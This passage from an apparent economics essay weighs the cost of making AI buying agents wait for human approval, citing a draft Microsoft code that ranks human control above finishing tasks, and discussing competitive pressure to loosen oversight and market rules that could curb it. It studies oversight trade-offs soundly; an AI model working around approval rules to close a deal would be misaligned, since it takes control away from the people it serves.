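Even after these measures, some good offers will lapse. One view is that firms should accept these losses to keep people in charge. Microsoft takes a similar position on its own models in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft it opened to public consultation in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control as AI approaches superintelligence. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

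An agent that followed this ranking would let the truck go at 14:20 if the manager hadn't answered, even if it was almost certain she would have approved. Microsoft wrote the draft with larger dangers than freight in mind. It had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

Rivals may avoid these losses by letting their agents close deals without waiting for approval. For the furniture maker, the disadvantage was about 0.2 percent of its spending on trucks, which few firms would notice. It could be much larger in other trades. If half of a dealer's worthwhile offers were outside its agent's mandate, and a third of those lapsed during the wait, the dealer would lose one good deal in six. The pressure that Gwern describes would then be strong, although the dealer could relieve much of it by raising the agent's limits and approving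 offers faster.

The pressure will also grow as agents improve. When the buying agent could recognise most of the bad oak itself, a perfect review of each lot added only $9. If the agent comes to catch nearly all the bad oak, a routine review will cost more than it adds, much as human partners became a burden in advanced chess. The firm should then let the agent buy oak without asking. It would still have good reason to cap the total, as protection against a rare and very large failure that doesn't show up in the average profit on oak.

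Competition is most likely to lead firms to control their agents too little when others bear part of the damage. If a faulty agent floods suppliers with orders that its owner can't pay for, the owner gets all the benefit of skipping checks, while the suppliers bear part of the loss. Rules that bind everyone can prevent this, as the American market access rule does for brokers. Batch auctions and common deadlines for job offers also reduce the disadvantage of being slow. There appears to be no such rule for AI negotiators in ordinary trade, so for now a firm that insists on approving unusual deals bears the loss of any that fall through as a result.
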